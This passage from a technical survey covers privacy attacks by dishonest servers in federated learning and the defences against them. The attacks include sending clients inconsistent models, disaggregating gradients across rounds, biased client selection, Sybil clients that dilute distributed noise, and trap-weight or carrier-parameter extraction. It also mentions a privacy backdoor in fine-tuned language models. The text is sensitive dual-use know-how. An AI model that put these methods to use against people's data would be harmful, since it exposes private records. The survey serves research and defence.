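If the server can read the sum, all the honest clients in it trained the same model. This rules out gradient suppression and canary gradients aimed at one client. In a canary attack, the server may zero only two parameters in the models it sends to the other clients, but even that change gives those models a completely different hash from the target's.

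Clients who collude with the server can tell it their secrets, which let it subtract the masks they share with A. The masks that A shares with honest clients still protect A. In the earlier example with 333 colluders among 1,000 clients, those masks would cancel only if at least 333 other honest clients had received the same model as A.

In *Flamingo* and the protocol by Bell's group, each client shares masks with only a few neighbours, so two clients with different models may not share a mask. This is harmless as long as the honest clients form one connected network, because some pair of neighbours must then have different models, and their masks spoil the sum. *Flamingo*'s decryptors refuse to help if the online clients don't form a connected network. *Flamingo* also makes the network dense enough that it almost certainly stays connected even after removing dropouts and malicious clients.

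All of this depends on genuine public keys, because a server that could pose as B and C could compute A's masks for any model. *Flamingo* therefore requires a trusted register of keys, such as the public key directories developed for encrypted messaging. *Flamingo*'s keys are long-term, so the register doesn't need new ones every round. Pasquini and colleagues write that model inconsistency is much harder to prevent without a register.

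Comparing signed hashes also exposes the attack, because every honest client sees the mismatch. Model-dependent masks leave the server with a useless number, but the clients don't find out that it tried to cheat, so it can blame a technical fault and try again in the next round.

Either method also lets one malicious client ruin a round for everyone, by signing a false hash or using the wrong model in its masks. This adds little risk, because a client can already ruin the sum in both protocols by using the wrong masks, as Ma and colleagues point out. They describe an extension of *Flamingo* that lets an honest server detect an incorrect sum but not identify the client that caused it.

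The published descriptions bind the masks only to the model. The server usually also sends training settings, such as the learning rate, which affect the update. A system that uses either method should include these settings in the hash.

Neither method stops the server from sending every client the same manipulated model, as Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge, so attacks that isolate single records with one shared model still work. Protocols without pairwise masks need a different check. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), for instance, clients compare authentication codes received through several intermediate servers.

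### When clients train at their own pace

Both methods assume that all clients in a round start from the same model, but some systems deliberately let clients start from different ones. *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (Nguyen, Malik and colleagues, 2022) found that synchronous training does not scale efficiently beyond a few hundred clients training in parallel. In its alternative, FedBuff, clients train at their own pace and return their changes to the model. The server collects these changes in a buffer and updates the model whenever the buffer is full.

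A buffer can therefore contain updates based on different models even if the server is honest. Suppose A is slow and still training version 5 of the model while B and C are training version 7. If the masks depended on the model, A's masks would not cancel, and the honest server would get a meaningless number.

Ordinary pairwise masks don't work well in buffered asynchronous federated learning either, because clients cannot know in advance whose updates will share a buffer. Masks made for different rounds may also fail to cancel. *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2021) solves this with masks that, according to the workshop version, cancel even when they come from different rounds. But such a protocol accepts updates from different models by design, which is what a server needs for gradient suppression. Pasquini and colleagues considered this case difficult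 and left it open. *Buffered Asynchronous Secure Aggregation for Cross-Device Federated Learning* (2024) presents a later protocol but also leaves malicious servers to future work.

More recent protocols let clients check that a model results from combining real updates, without requiring all clients to have the same model. *Buffalo* (Taiello, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with a single server. Each client encrypts its update with a fresh key. Once the buffer of updates is full, clients acting as assistants help the server recover the sum of the keys, so it can decrypt the sum of the updates but not any individual update.

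To let clients check the result, *Buffalo* uses a hash $H$ with a special property:

$$H(x + y) = H(x) \cdot H(y)$$

Each client hashes its update and signs a commitment to the hash, which fixes the value without revealing it. The server later sends back the sum, the combined hash and all the signed commitments. Before training again, each client checks the combined hash against the commitments, then hashes the sum and checks that the result matches the combined hash. If the server had replaced the sum, the two would not match.

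The server sends this proof only to clients whose updates were in the buffer. As described, the protocol therefore gives first-time participants no way to check their starting model. This is a serious gap in large networks, where most phones may take part only once. *Buffalo* also requires more than two thirds of the assistants to be honest and online, and relies on a trusted party to create some of the keys. Taiello and colleagues suggest ways to replace that party for most of the setup, but they know of none for one of the encryption schemes.

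The protection also slows training. In tests by Taiello and colleagues, a model that predicts blood glucose took 73 hours to train with *Buffalo* and 28 without encryption. A model that classifies celebrity photographs took 55 hours with *Buffalo* and 7 without encryption, and one that detects the sentiment of short texts took 78 and 7. An earlier protocol adapted to asynchronous training was slower than *Buffalo* in all three tests, even though it didn't let clients check the sum. Taiello and colleagues also write that two other protocols suit asynchronous training, but that OPA does not protect the sum against a malicious server and Willow checks only that the server adds each update at most once.

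To prevent model inconsistency, the encryption has to depend on the model itself, as it does in the methods of Pasquini's and Ma's groups. Taiello and colleagues suggest that including the round number in the encryption would be enough for synchronous training. The round number alone would not be enough, because in gradient suppression the clients receive different models in the same round.

Another approach divides the server's job among several servers. *Asynchronous Secure Federated Learning with Byzantine aggregators* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of aggregators, fewer than a third of which may be malicious. Each aggregator collects updates from its own set of clients, and the aggregators then exchange their totals. An aggregator cannot wait for all the others because some may never respond, so the aggregators can end up with slightly different models. Clients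 therefore cannot check a model by comparing it with other clients' models.

In the protocol by Del Pozzo and colleagues, each model comes with a certificate. An aggregator sends the others the totals it used and proofs that these are correct. The others check the proofs, combine the totals themselves and sign the result. Their signatures are merged into one, which the client verifies before training. With ten aggregators, of which up to three may be malicious, the detailed version of the protocol requires seven signatures, so at least four honest aggregators have checked the model. The researchers added the certificate mainly to stop malicious aggregators from derailing the training, but it also prevents an aggregator from sending one client a model it made up.

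In tests by Del Pozzo and colleagues, the cryptography took clients little time. This time did not grow with the number of clients, and it was about a tenth of the training time when clients held more data. However, the scheme assumes that clients may crash but never act maliciously, while *Flamingo* allows for some clients colluding with the server. It also needs several aggregators that aren't all controlled by the same dishonest operator. Taiello's group rejects designs with more than one server as unrealistic, although *Buffalo* also spreads trust through assistants.

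Checking that each client's model is genuine doesn't ensure that all clients have the same one. In the attack that uses a well-trained and a barely trained model, both could be genuine versions from different stages of the same training run. Asynchronous systems would therefore also need to limit how old a client's model can be.

### Personalised models

In personalised federated learning, clients are meant to end up with different models, each suited to one client's data. Whether model-dependent masks can work depends on where the models start to differ. If all clients receive the same model and adapt it on their own devices, they can hash the version they received. If they keep some layers private and send updates only for the rest, they can hash the shared layers.

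If the server sends different models to different clients, the masks cancel only among clients that received the same model. The clients would have to form a separate group for each model, with its own sum and minimum size. A client with a unique model could not take part, because its group's sum would be just its own update.

If a system lets the server choose a different model for every client, a client has no simple way to tell personalisation from an attack. Neither Pasquini's group nor Ma's discusses this case. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* recommends checking that all clients have the same model. In the same paragraph, it mentions that differences between global and local models might help personalised training, but it doesn't explain how to combine such training with the check.

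## Choosing whose updates are added together

A server that sends every client the same model passes a consistency check, but it still decides who takes part in each round and therefore which updates each sum contains. If it chooses the sums well, or collects enough of them, it can calculate individual updates by subtraction.

### Comparing sums from different rounds

Suppose A, B and C hold 4, 7 and 2 as before, but only two take part in each round. Over three rounds, the server receives A + B = 11, B + C = 9 and A + C = 6. These sums add up to 26 and count every client twice, so the three clients together hold 13. Subtracting each sum from 13 gives 2 for C, 4 for A and 7 for B.

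Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Disaggregation*, turned this into an attack on secure aggregation. In matrix form, the example is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 11 \\ 9 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 7 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and in general $G_{\text{sum}} = P\, G_{\text{ind}}$. Each row of $G_{\text{sum}}$ is the sum from one round, and each row of $G_{\text{ind}}$ is one client's update. The participation matrix $P$ has a 1 wherever a client took part in a round and a 0 elsewhere. To solve for every client's update, the server needs at least as many rounds as there are clients.

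The calculation is accurate only if each client's update stays the same from round to round. Updates normally change as the model is trained, so the server sends out the same model each time. The clients' data must also stay roughly the same. If C's value had risen from 2 to 3 before the third round, the last sum would have been 7, and the server would have calculated 4.5, 6.5 and 2.5. *FedAttr* avoids this problem because its overlapping sums come from the same round.

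The server also needs to know $P$. If it keeps a record of who took part, it can solve the equation directly by linear regression. Lam and colleagues also consider an attacker who has the sums but no such record, for example someone with read access to a company's servers and some influence over when the model changes. This attacker can use device statistics instead. Google's system, for instance, logs how often each device has trained, so that training doesn't drain batteries.

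These counts narrow down the possibilities. If a client trained three times in rounds 1 to 5 and twice in rounds 6 to 10, its column $p_k$ in $P$ must contain three ones among the first five entries and two among the next five. The column must also fit the sums. Every parameter gives the attacker one column of sums, which is a weighted combination of the clients' participation columns. With enough parameters, the attacker can reverse this and express each participation column as a combination of the columns of sums. The attack therefore searches for

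$$\min_{p_k \in \{0,1\}^n} \lVert N p_k \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_k\, p_k = c_k$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds, $N$ is a matrix for which $N p_k = 0$ exactly when $p_k$ is such a combination, and the condition on the right expresses the known counts. The attacker can run this search for each client separately and in parallel.

In tests on random vectors with 10% of clients participating in each round, the attack reconstructed the full matrix for 128 clients from 256 rounds and for 1,024 clients from 2,048 rounds. The attacker knew how often each client had participated in every block of ten rounds. The attack was harder when more clients took part in each round. With 40% participation, it recovered nothing for 1,024 clients within the time allowed for the search, even after 5,120 rounds.

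Lam and colleagues also tested the attack on FedAvg updates from 100 clients over 200 rounds, using a small image network. With a frozen model, the attack usually recovered all of $P$. It was less reliable when clients trained on a random 90% of their data each time, and in the worst case it recovered only 6% of the columns. When the model trained at a low learning rate, the attack recovered all of $P$ if clients made one local pass over their data, but none of it if they made 32. At a learning rate ten times higher, the attack typically failed.

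Separating the updates made gradient inversion more effective. An image reconstructed from the sum of ten FedAvg updates scored 13.3 decibels, and an image reconstructed from a single update scored 16.0. When the attack had separated a client from 99 others, the reconstructed image scored 18.6. This was better than the result from a single update because the attack recovers a client's average update over many rounds, and averaging reduces the randomness of local training.

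Freezing the model for 2,048 rounds would delay training by more rounds than some full training runs take. For a million phones, the server would need at least a million rounds. It can reduce this number by repeatedly selecting from a small pool of phones that includes its target.

### Keeping clients in fixed groups

*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) showed that ordinary random selection produces these overlaps even if the server doesn't design them. If a fixed share of $N$ clients takes part in each round and their updates don't change between rounds, the server can calculate every client's update after $N$ rounds, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as $N$ grows.

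They propose a guarantee that covers any number of rounds. Whatever combination of sums the server calculates, the result must have the form

$$\sum_i a_i \sum_{j \in S_i} x_j, \qquad |S_i| \ge T$$

where $x_j$ is client $j$'s update. In other words, the server can learn only combinations of group totals, each covering at least $T$ clients with equal weight. The equal weights matter because a total like $100x_A + x_B$ contains two clients but almost reveals A's update.

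The simplest way to meet this guarantee is to divide the clients into fixed groups and have each group take part only as a whole. If A and B always take part together, every sum contains either both of them or neither, so the server cannot separate them by subtracting one sum from another. But one missing client keeps its whole group out of the round. If each client is independently available 90% of the time, a group of 12 is complete only 28% of the time.

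For this reason, So and colleagues use smaller batches and combine several in each round. Both clients in a pair are available 81% of the time under the same assumption. With 120 clients and 12 per round, the server has ten possible selections if it uses fixed groups of 12, but about 50 million if it combines six fixed pairs. Larger batches protect clients better but reduce the average number of participants, which slows training. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the scheme reached almost the same accuracy as random selection.

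With pairs, the server may still learn A + B, where A's data is barely diluted. If B is a fake client, the server can subtract B's update and get A's. The scheme also assumes an honest-but-curious server, because the server chooses the batches. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), who present a more recent secure aggregation protocol in *Armadillo*, recommend this kind of partitioning to protect against comparisons across rounds, but they treat the choice of clients as a separate problem from secure aggregation.

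Clients could enforce the batches themselves if they knew who belonged to each one. The 2017 protocol for malicious servers already has them sign a list of the clients that haven't dropped out. They could refuse to help remove the masks if that list contained only part of a batch.

### Averaging only some models or parameters

Without secure aggregation, the server sees every update and can choose which ones to average. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2022) use this in their Preference Profiling Attack (*PPA*) to find out which class of data a client has most of, such as the product a shop sells most often or the expression a person usually has in selfies.

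The server briefly retrains each client's model on a few examples of every class. The more examples of a class the model was already trained on, the less it changes when retrained on that class. The server then uses a classifier it trained beforehand to predict the client's most common class from these changes. This requires the server to have a small dataset of its own that covers all classes.

In selective aggregation, the server averages the target's model with only a few others, because averaging all the clients' models would blur the differences between them. It chooses models that react to the target's apparent favourite class in the opposite way. The server sends the average back to the target, whose next update shows the preference more clearly. With ten clients, the server typically picks one to four models, and each client may receive a different average. This looks similar to ordinary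 training, where servers often average only some of the clients' models because others are slow or offline.

The attack correctly identified the most common class in 98% of cases on CIFAR-10, 90% on MNIST, 88% for facial expressions and 78% for products. Zhou and colleagues report that it worked with up to 100 clients. The server does not need to control the clients, which train as instructed, but it must see their individual models to compare them. Secure aggregation, which was off in this attack, would hide these models.

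Li, Zhang and Luo (2026), in *FedCVESA*, published in July 2026, describe an attack that chooses separately for each parameter. The server changes the target clients' training objective so that the values of certain parameters, the carriers, come to resemble the pixels of a private image. The new objective is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{ce}} - \gamma L_{\text{corr}}$$

where $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{corr}}$ is the correlation between the carriers and the pixels, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the attack.

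Ordinary averaging would mix the carriers with other clients' values. In segmented aggregation, the server copies the carriers from the target's model and averages everything else:

$$w_{t+1}(j) = \begin{cases} w_t^c(j) & \text{if } j \text{ is a carrier of target } c \\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_k w_t^k(j) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients. The target starts the next round with its own carrier values, so the image becomes clearer over time. At the end, the server reads the carriers in order and rescales them to pixel values.

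A 32-by-32-pixel colour image needs 3,072 carriers. In the main CIFAR-10 test, Li and colleagues encoded one image from each of five of the ten clients in a network of 11.17 million parameters, so the carriers made up about 0.14% of the network. In the best case, the recovered pixels were off by an average of 5.2% of their true values. The model's accuracy stayed at about 81% whatever the strength of the attack. When they encoded 50 images from each of the ten clients, the average error was 15.9%, and accuracy was still 80.85%.

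This attack requires far more control than Zhou's. The server has to change the training software on the target's device and specify which images to encode. It also needs the target's individual upload, so secure aggregation was off here too. With this access, the server can read the image directly from the upload. Segmented aggregation preserves the image between rounds and leaves a copy in the final model, where anyone who knows the carriers' positions can extract it.

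### Leaving the target out of a second round

A server that chooses the participants needs only two rounds to isolate one client's update under secure aggregation. Nguyen, Thai and colleagues call this biased selection in *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022). The server first selects A, B and C, then sends the same model to only B and C and subtracts the second sum from the first, which leaves A's update. A curious server could subtract *FedAttr*'s sums in the same way. A minimum group size doesn't prevent this, because the server can compare a round of 1,000 clients with a round of 999 of them.

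The server can also wait until training has nearly finished. The model then hardly changes between rounds, so the server doesn't have to send the same model twice, which could arouse suspicion.

Nguyen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, six of whom took part in each round. After 100 rounds of normal training, the server used two more rounds to estimate one client's model, then ran a standard membership inference attack on that estimate. The attack was right 74.3% of the time on average and 92% for the most exposed class, compared with 50% for guessing.

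Having only six clients per round favours the attacker. The other five train on randomly ordered batches, so their updates differ slightly between the two rounds, and these differences remain in the result. With 999 other clients, the total difference would be about 14 times as large, assuming the individual differences are independent and similar in size, while A's update would be no larger.

The other version of the attack avoids this error by using colluding clients. The server selects only A and clients that tell it their updates, then subtracts those updates from the sum to get A's update exactly, in a single round. The colluding clients can also be Sybil clients.

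### Selecting clients at random, with proof

Nguyen and colleagues propose taking the choice of participants away from the server. Colluding clients could exploit a simple approach that uses a public formula to calculate the selection from the clients' registered keys and the round number. They could register last and try out keys until the formula favoured them or a chosen target.

Their protocol instead uses a verifiable random function. A client applies this function to an input with its secret key and gets an output that nobody else can predict, along with a proof that anyone can check using its public key. A round works as follows:

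1. The clients and the server derive a fresh random value from recent blocks of a public blockchain.
2. Each client applies its function to this value. It is selected if the output falls below a threshold, which is set so that, for example, 1% of clients qualify. Selected clients send the server their proofs.
3. The server publishes a short commitment to the list of selected clients on the blockchain and sends each of them a proof that it is on the list.
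4. A client that the server has left out can publish its own proof on the blockchain, which forces the server to include it.

The server cannot favour a target because it cannot predict or change the target's output. With a million clients, 1% of which take part in each round, the server took 5.8 seconds per round to check the proofs, and each client needed 0.031 seconds. The parties also have to wait for new blocks before the selection is final.

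The protocol assumes a limit on the share of clients that collude with the server, but the server compiles the list of registered keys, so it can still add fake clients. Random selection means it needs far more of them. In a population of a million real phones, a server that chooses freely needs only 99 fakes to fill a round of 100 around one target. Under random selection, it would need about 99 million fakes to make 99% of the population fake, and a selected phone would still be the only real one in its round just 37% of the time.

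Random selection does not prevent gradient disaggregation. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the probability that two consecutive rounds differ by exactly one client, and So and colleagues show that random selection exposes every client if the model stays frozen for enough rounds. Selecting whole batches of clients at random would address both problems. Random selection also makes little difference among ten hospitals that all take part in every round, because the server can still leave one out by treating it as having dropped out.

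### How fake clients weaken shared noise

Noise can protect an update even after the server has isolated it, provided there is enough of it. Differential privacy makes this precise by limiting how much one record can affect the probability of any result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. A randomised method $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every set $R$ of possible results,

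$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta$$

The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the probabilities of a result with and without one record, and $\delta$ allows a small exception. If $\delta$ is negligible, a budget of 1 means that one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. The budget of 10 in the *ARES* tests allows a factor of about 22,000.

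To achieve this in training, clients first clip their gradients, which means scaling down any gradient longer than a fixed bound. The server or the clients then add Gaussian noise in proportion to that bound. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the noise that the sum needs for the intended protection. With central noise, the server adds the noise. With distributed noise, each client adds a small share. With local noise, each client adds enough to protect itself without relying on anyone else.

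Suppose the sum of the updates needs noise with variance $s^2$, and 100 clients each add independent noise with variance $s^2/100$. These variances add up to $s^2$, but each client's own noise has a standard deviation of only $s/10$. If 99 of the clients are fake and add no noise, the only noise left is the target's, which has a tenth of the intended standard deviation.

| Noise | Added by each client | In the sum of 100 real clients | On the target if the other 99 are fake |
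|---|---|---|---|
| Central | none | $s$ | none, if the server leaves it out |
| Distributed | $0.1s$ | $s$ | $0.1s$ |
| Local | $s$ | $10s$ | $s$ |

Larger rounds leave an isolated client with even less protection. In a round of 10,000 clients, each client adds noise with only a hundredth of the intended standard deviation.

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. The server selects one target along with Sybil clients that it controls, and sends out a model with trap weights, which the same group had introduced in 2021. The Sybil clients submit zeros, or other values the server knows, and add no noise. This leaves the server with the target's update and only the target's own small share of noise, and it uses the trap weights to extract records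 from that update. The sum contains less noise than under gradient suppression, where silenced clients still add their shares of noise.

In one test, Boenisch and colleagues used 50 clients, each holding 20 CIFAR-10 images. They replaced some of the clients with fakes and counted how many of the target's images the server could isolate from all others.

| Real clients among the 50, including the target | Target's images isolated |
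|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% |
| 20 | 25.0% |
| 30 | 13.3% |
| 40 | 0% |

The paper's text gives 95% for the case with only one real client. The attack still isolates some images when many of the other clients are real, but those rounds contain more noise.

An isolated image may still be too noisy to recognise. The average signal-to-noise ratio in this test was only 0.015, even when all the other clients were fake. But trap weights often isolate the same image at many neurons, up to 70 times in one test with 1,000 neurons. The noise at each neuron is independent, so averaging 70 copies would make it about eight times smaller. The server doesn't know which copies belong together, so Boenisch and colleagues automatically grouped similar ones before averaging them, which produced clearer images. The attack also recovered text from film reviews despite the noise.

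Clipping also protects some records less than others. It limits the length of a whole layer's gradient, but the server extracts records from individual neurons. If a few neurons have large gradients and the rest have small ones, the layer can stay within the limit while the large gradients clearly exceed the noise. Boenisch and colleagues showed that a server can change the model to cause this.

### Whether the server can supply the fakes

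To carry out the attack, the server must be able to add fake devices to the system and select them. Boenisch and colleagues point out that Google researchers had already added 189 such devices to the training of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, alongside real users' phones. The researchers were not attacking users, but their project shows that an operator can do this. Boenisch and colleagues also consider a few employees acting together, since two or three people can often approve a change to a company's code.

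Clients would need a way to tell that the other clients are real and independent. A register of keys doesn't provide this if the server can register its own devices. A cryptographic proof that every client calculated its gradient correctly and added its noise doesn't provide it either, because fake clients can do both and then send the server their gradients and noise, which the server subtracts from the total.

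Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise themselves. They say that local noise makes the model significantly less accurate, and the table above shows why. With 100 clients, the sum contains ten times as much noise as it would with distributed noise. Reducing the noise in the average update to the same level would take 10,000 clients instead of 100. Local noise is therefore more practical for a network of phones than for a group of hospitals.

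Clients can add less noise if they can rely on a limit on the number of fakes. For example, if at most 50 of 100 clients are fake, each client can add noise with a fiftieth of the required variance. The real clients together then always add enough noise, and if all 100 are real, the noise in the sum has only 1.4 times the intended standard deviation. Clients can't rely much on such a limit if the server picks the participants, which is another reason to make selection verifiable.

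In practice, many people have neither option. The training software on a phone is usually proprietary, so users can't increase the noise, and they can leave only if the software lets them opt out. Boenisch and colleagues also considered a cryptographic protocol in which the participants jointly add the full noise before the server sees the sum. In 2023 they knew of no such protocol, and they expected the overhead to be impractical for updates with so many entries.

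### Servers that prove which code they run

Another approach lets the server add the noise but makes it prove that it does. The server runs the aggregation in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a procedure called remote attestation, the processor signs a hash of the code running there, and each client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published server code. The client then encrypts its update so that only this code can read it, and sends it to the server.

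If the attested code adds up the updates and then adds noise with standard deviation $s$, a target surrounded by 99 fake clients still gets the full noise, because the server can subtract the fakes' updates but not the noise. A round of 100 real clients gets the same noise, so the model is as accurate as it would be if an honest server added the noise centrally. The code must also limit how often the server can query the same client. Otherwise, the server could send the target the same model 100 times and average the results, which would reduce the noise's standard deviation to $s/10$.

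Boenisch and colleagues discuss trusted hardware mainly as a way to stop the server from manipulating the model. They also suggest publishing each version of the model, for example on a blockchain, so that clients can check that they received the published one. This would give outsiders access to the intermediate models, but hundreds or thousands of clients already receive them.

Boenisch and colleagues don't consider trusted hardware a complete solution, because it is vulnerable to side-channel attacks and even an unmanipulated model can leak training data. Clients must also trust their own software to check the signature and encrypt the update properly. Because the company that runs the server usually writes that software too, Boenisch and colleagues recommend making it open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

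## Whether a client can recognise a manipulated model

A consistency check accepts a manipulated model as long as every client receives it. Clients could also examine the model and sit out the round if it looks wrong, but researchers disagree about how well this works. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack designed to pass client-side checks. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) argues that under realistic conditions no attack is both effective and hard to notice, so these attacks pose no serious threat in practice.

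### Two checks and an attack that passes both

Garov and colleagues first showed that clients can detect most older attacks with two checks, one of which is on the model's weights. To use trap weights in an ordinary image network, the server has to make the convolutional layers pass the image through unchanged, which leaves filters with a single non-zero entry. The check divides a filter's largest entry by the sum of the others, ignoring signs. This ratio is infinite for a filter that only copies its input, but it stayed below 0.3 in the 12 networks they measured.

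The other check looks for a single record that dominates the gradient, as in Wen's magnification attack. A client can compute the gradient of each of its records separately. If $s_i$ is the size of record $i$'s gradient in one layer, the check computes

$$\frac{\max_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i - \max_i s_i}$$

for every layer and takes the highest value. With 64 equally large gradients, the ratio is 1/63, or about 0.016. If one gradient is 100 times as large as each of the others, it is about 1.6. An honest model can also produce a high value, for example when it overfits. The client should still withhold its update in that case, because the update would expose a record.

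Garov's group tested whether weaker versions of magnification could pass both checks. On 100 batches of 128 small photographs, the strongest version recovered an image from 77 batches, but no version recovered an image undetected from more than eight. The group's own attack recovered an image from 90 batches, and neither check flagged any of these.

The attack extracts one image at a time. With ResNet18 and batches of 64 to 512 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, it reconstructed an image well in 87% to 99% of batches. For batches of 64 ImageNet photographs, the rate was 82%. Under secure aggregation with four or eight clients, the rate was 41% to 61%. The server can send every client the same model, so comparing the models that clients receive would not stop the attack.

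These results apply to image networks with batch normalisation and to clients that compute a single gradient per round. The server also needs some data of its own to prepare the model, though this data need not closely resemble the clients' data. A model prepared with everyday photographs still worked on 98% of batches of skin images.

### The argument that effective attacks are easy to notice

Wang and Li begin with attacks that add a layer to the model. A client's software normally builds the network itself and takes only the parameter values from the server. If the server sends values for a layer that the client has not defined, the software reports an error or ignores them.

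They agree that clients can detect most handmade changes to the parameters, but found that the gradient check misses Fowl's binning attack. The check's value stays near zero because binning separates many records instead of letting one dominate. The weights still look odd because every neuron in the layer has the same ones.

They make two arguments against the attack by Garov's group. The first concerns the attack's use of batch normalisation, which rescales each record's values using averages over the whole batch. Each record's gradient therefore depends on the other records, and the attack uses this dependence to raise the chance of singling out one record from about 37% to over 90%. Many newer networks instead use layer or group normalisation, which treat each record separately. Federated systems also have reason to avoid batch normalisation, because the averages differ between clients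 and can make the shared model less accurate.

The second argument is that FedAvg undoes the manipulation. The client trains the model on its ordinary task, so each local step moves the parameters away from the values the server chose.

Wang and Li's first argument supports a weaker conclusion than they draw from it. By their own derivation, removing batch normalisation only lowers the chance of isolating a record to 37%, the same as for Wen's attack. The second argument is stronger, since Garov and colleagues designed their attack for a single gradient step. Wang and Li cite that group's finding that the attack weakened after five rounds of FedSGD, but they ran no experiments of their own on either argument.

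### A test before training starts

Wang and Li also propose a test that a client runs on each model it receives. The client takes five gradient steps on 128 of its own records. After each step, it records the mean, the standard deviation and the largest absolute value of the parameters in the layers that attackers usually change. For batch normalisation layers, it records the same statistics for their outputs. It then compares each new value $x$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the earlier ones:

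$$Z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The client refuses to take part if any score exceeds a threshold, because ordinary training should change a manipulated model more abruptly than an honest one.

The published evidence for the test covers only Wen's magnification attack on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100. Under attack, the mean of the last layer's biases scored almost 100 billion, while the highest scores of an honest ResNet18 stayed below 4,000 throughout training. The standard deviation of the attacked model's last-layer weights scored only 2,160, so it would not have distinguished the two models.

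Wang and Li report no threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate for the test. They describe it as a defence against all known attacks of this kind, but did not run it on the attack by Garov's group. The test took less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, and a phone would probably need longer.

### What local training protects against

*Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) seems to support the view that the threat is small. Zhu, Huang and Xie tested nine attacks in simulated systems with 10 or 100 clients that each took many local steps per round. According to the abstract, none of the attacks could effectively breach clients' data in realistic settings, even without a defence.

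In one test, the original gradient inversion method produced barely recognisable reconstructions when each client trained on about 500 small photographs in batches of ten. The attack fails because, after dozens of training steps, the client's update no longer resembles the gradient of any one batch.

The study provides little evidence about a dishonest server, because seven of the eight server-side attacks work with an honest model. The exception is Fowl's binning attack, which still recovered high-quality images after many local steps, according to the body of the paper. The study did not test gradient suppression or trap weights. Zhu, Huang and Xie object that the layers inserted for binning make the shared model train much worse, but a server could insert them for one round and then return to the normal model. The stronger objection is that a client can easily notice an extra layer.

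### Comparing the model with an earlier one

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) did test the attack by Garov's group in a second detection study, *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They criticise Wang and Li's test for monitoring a fixed set of layers and propose three checks of their own. The first searches all linear layers for patterns that training is very unlikely to produce, such as neurons with nearly identical weights or evenly spaced biases.

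For the other two checks, the client keeps the model it trained in its last round. It runs the old and new models on its own records and compares the loss and the size of the gradient for each record. Honest training usually changes these gradually, but a model prepared to extract data behaves very differently from the previous one. Garov and colleagues had thought that tracking the loss was unlikely to reveal their attack, because a single client's loss varies a lot from round to round. Comparing two models on the same records should remove some of that variation.

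Carletti and colleagues tested the checks together on four attacks, including the one by Garov's group. They ran 22 combinations ten times each, using five image datasets, several networks and groups of 10 or 100 clients. The checks caught every attack. In the six combinations that used the attack by Garov's group, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 7.3%.

False alarms were more common in some of the other tests. With ten clients, the checks wrongly flagged 33.9% of honest rounds in one combination and 24.3% in another. More cautious thresholds reduced these rates to 4.1% and 3.7%, and the checks still caught nearly all attacks. The client misses only one round for each false alarm. But at a rate of 4.1%, a hospital would get about 20 false alarms in 500 honest rounds, which would make it hard to tell when an alarm was real.

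The comparison also depends on having a trustworthy earlier model. If the server was already cheating in the client's last round, the saved model is a poor reference. A phone taking part for the first time has no saved model, so Carletti's group has it use a randomly initialised one. The checks still worked when only 30% of clients took part in each round, which leaves many clients with an outdated model. In these tests, an attacked model looked more suspicious than an honest one about 99% of the time.

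On a data-centre graphics card, all three checks together took about 12 seconds for ResNet18 and 32 seconds for a smaller network with large linear layers. Most of the work is computing a separate gradient for every record under both models, which would be a considerable burden for a phone.

### Attacks published since then

Both detection studies date from 2025, so neither covers the attacks published in 2026, and no later study appears to have tested those attacks. The weight check by Carletti's group might catch *ARES*, because it caught another attack that uses binning in a network's existing linear layers, but this is a guess.

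Other new attacks fall outside what the two studies examined. Both studies tested only image models, whereas *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a privacy backdoor for language models that clients fine-tune together. A privacy backdoor is a hidden change to a model's parameters that makes it leak training data. *FedCVESA*, the attack by Li and colleagues, changes the training objective, so to notice it, a client would have to check its training instructions as well as the parameters it receives.

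### Adding copies so that no record stands alone

Clients can also protect themselves without recognising the attack. In *OASIS* (Jeter, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), each client adds altered copies of its images to the batch, so the server recovers several overlapping pictures instead of one.

The earlier image has pixel values (0.2, 0.7) and $\delta = -0.5$. Rotating it by 180 degrees gives (0.7, 0.2), which has the same average brightness and so falls into the same bin. If the rotated copy has the same $\delta$, the summed weight gradients are $(-0.45, -0.45)$ and the summed bias gradient is $-1$. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (0.45, 0.45), a uniform grey.

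More generally, Jeter and colleagues prove that if two records in a batch activate exactly the same neurons in the manipulated layer, the server cannot isolate either record with either of two methods. The first method needs a neuron that only the target record activates, and the second needs two sums that differ only by that record. Neither exists, because both records activate the same neurons. The proof does not cover other methods.

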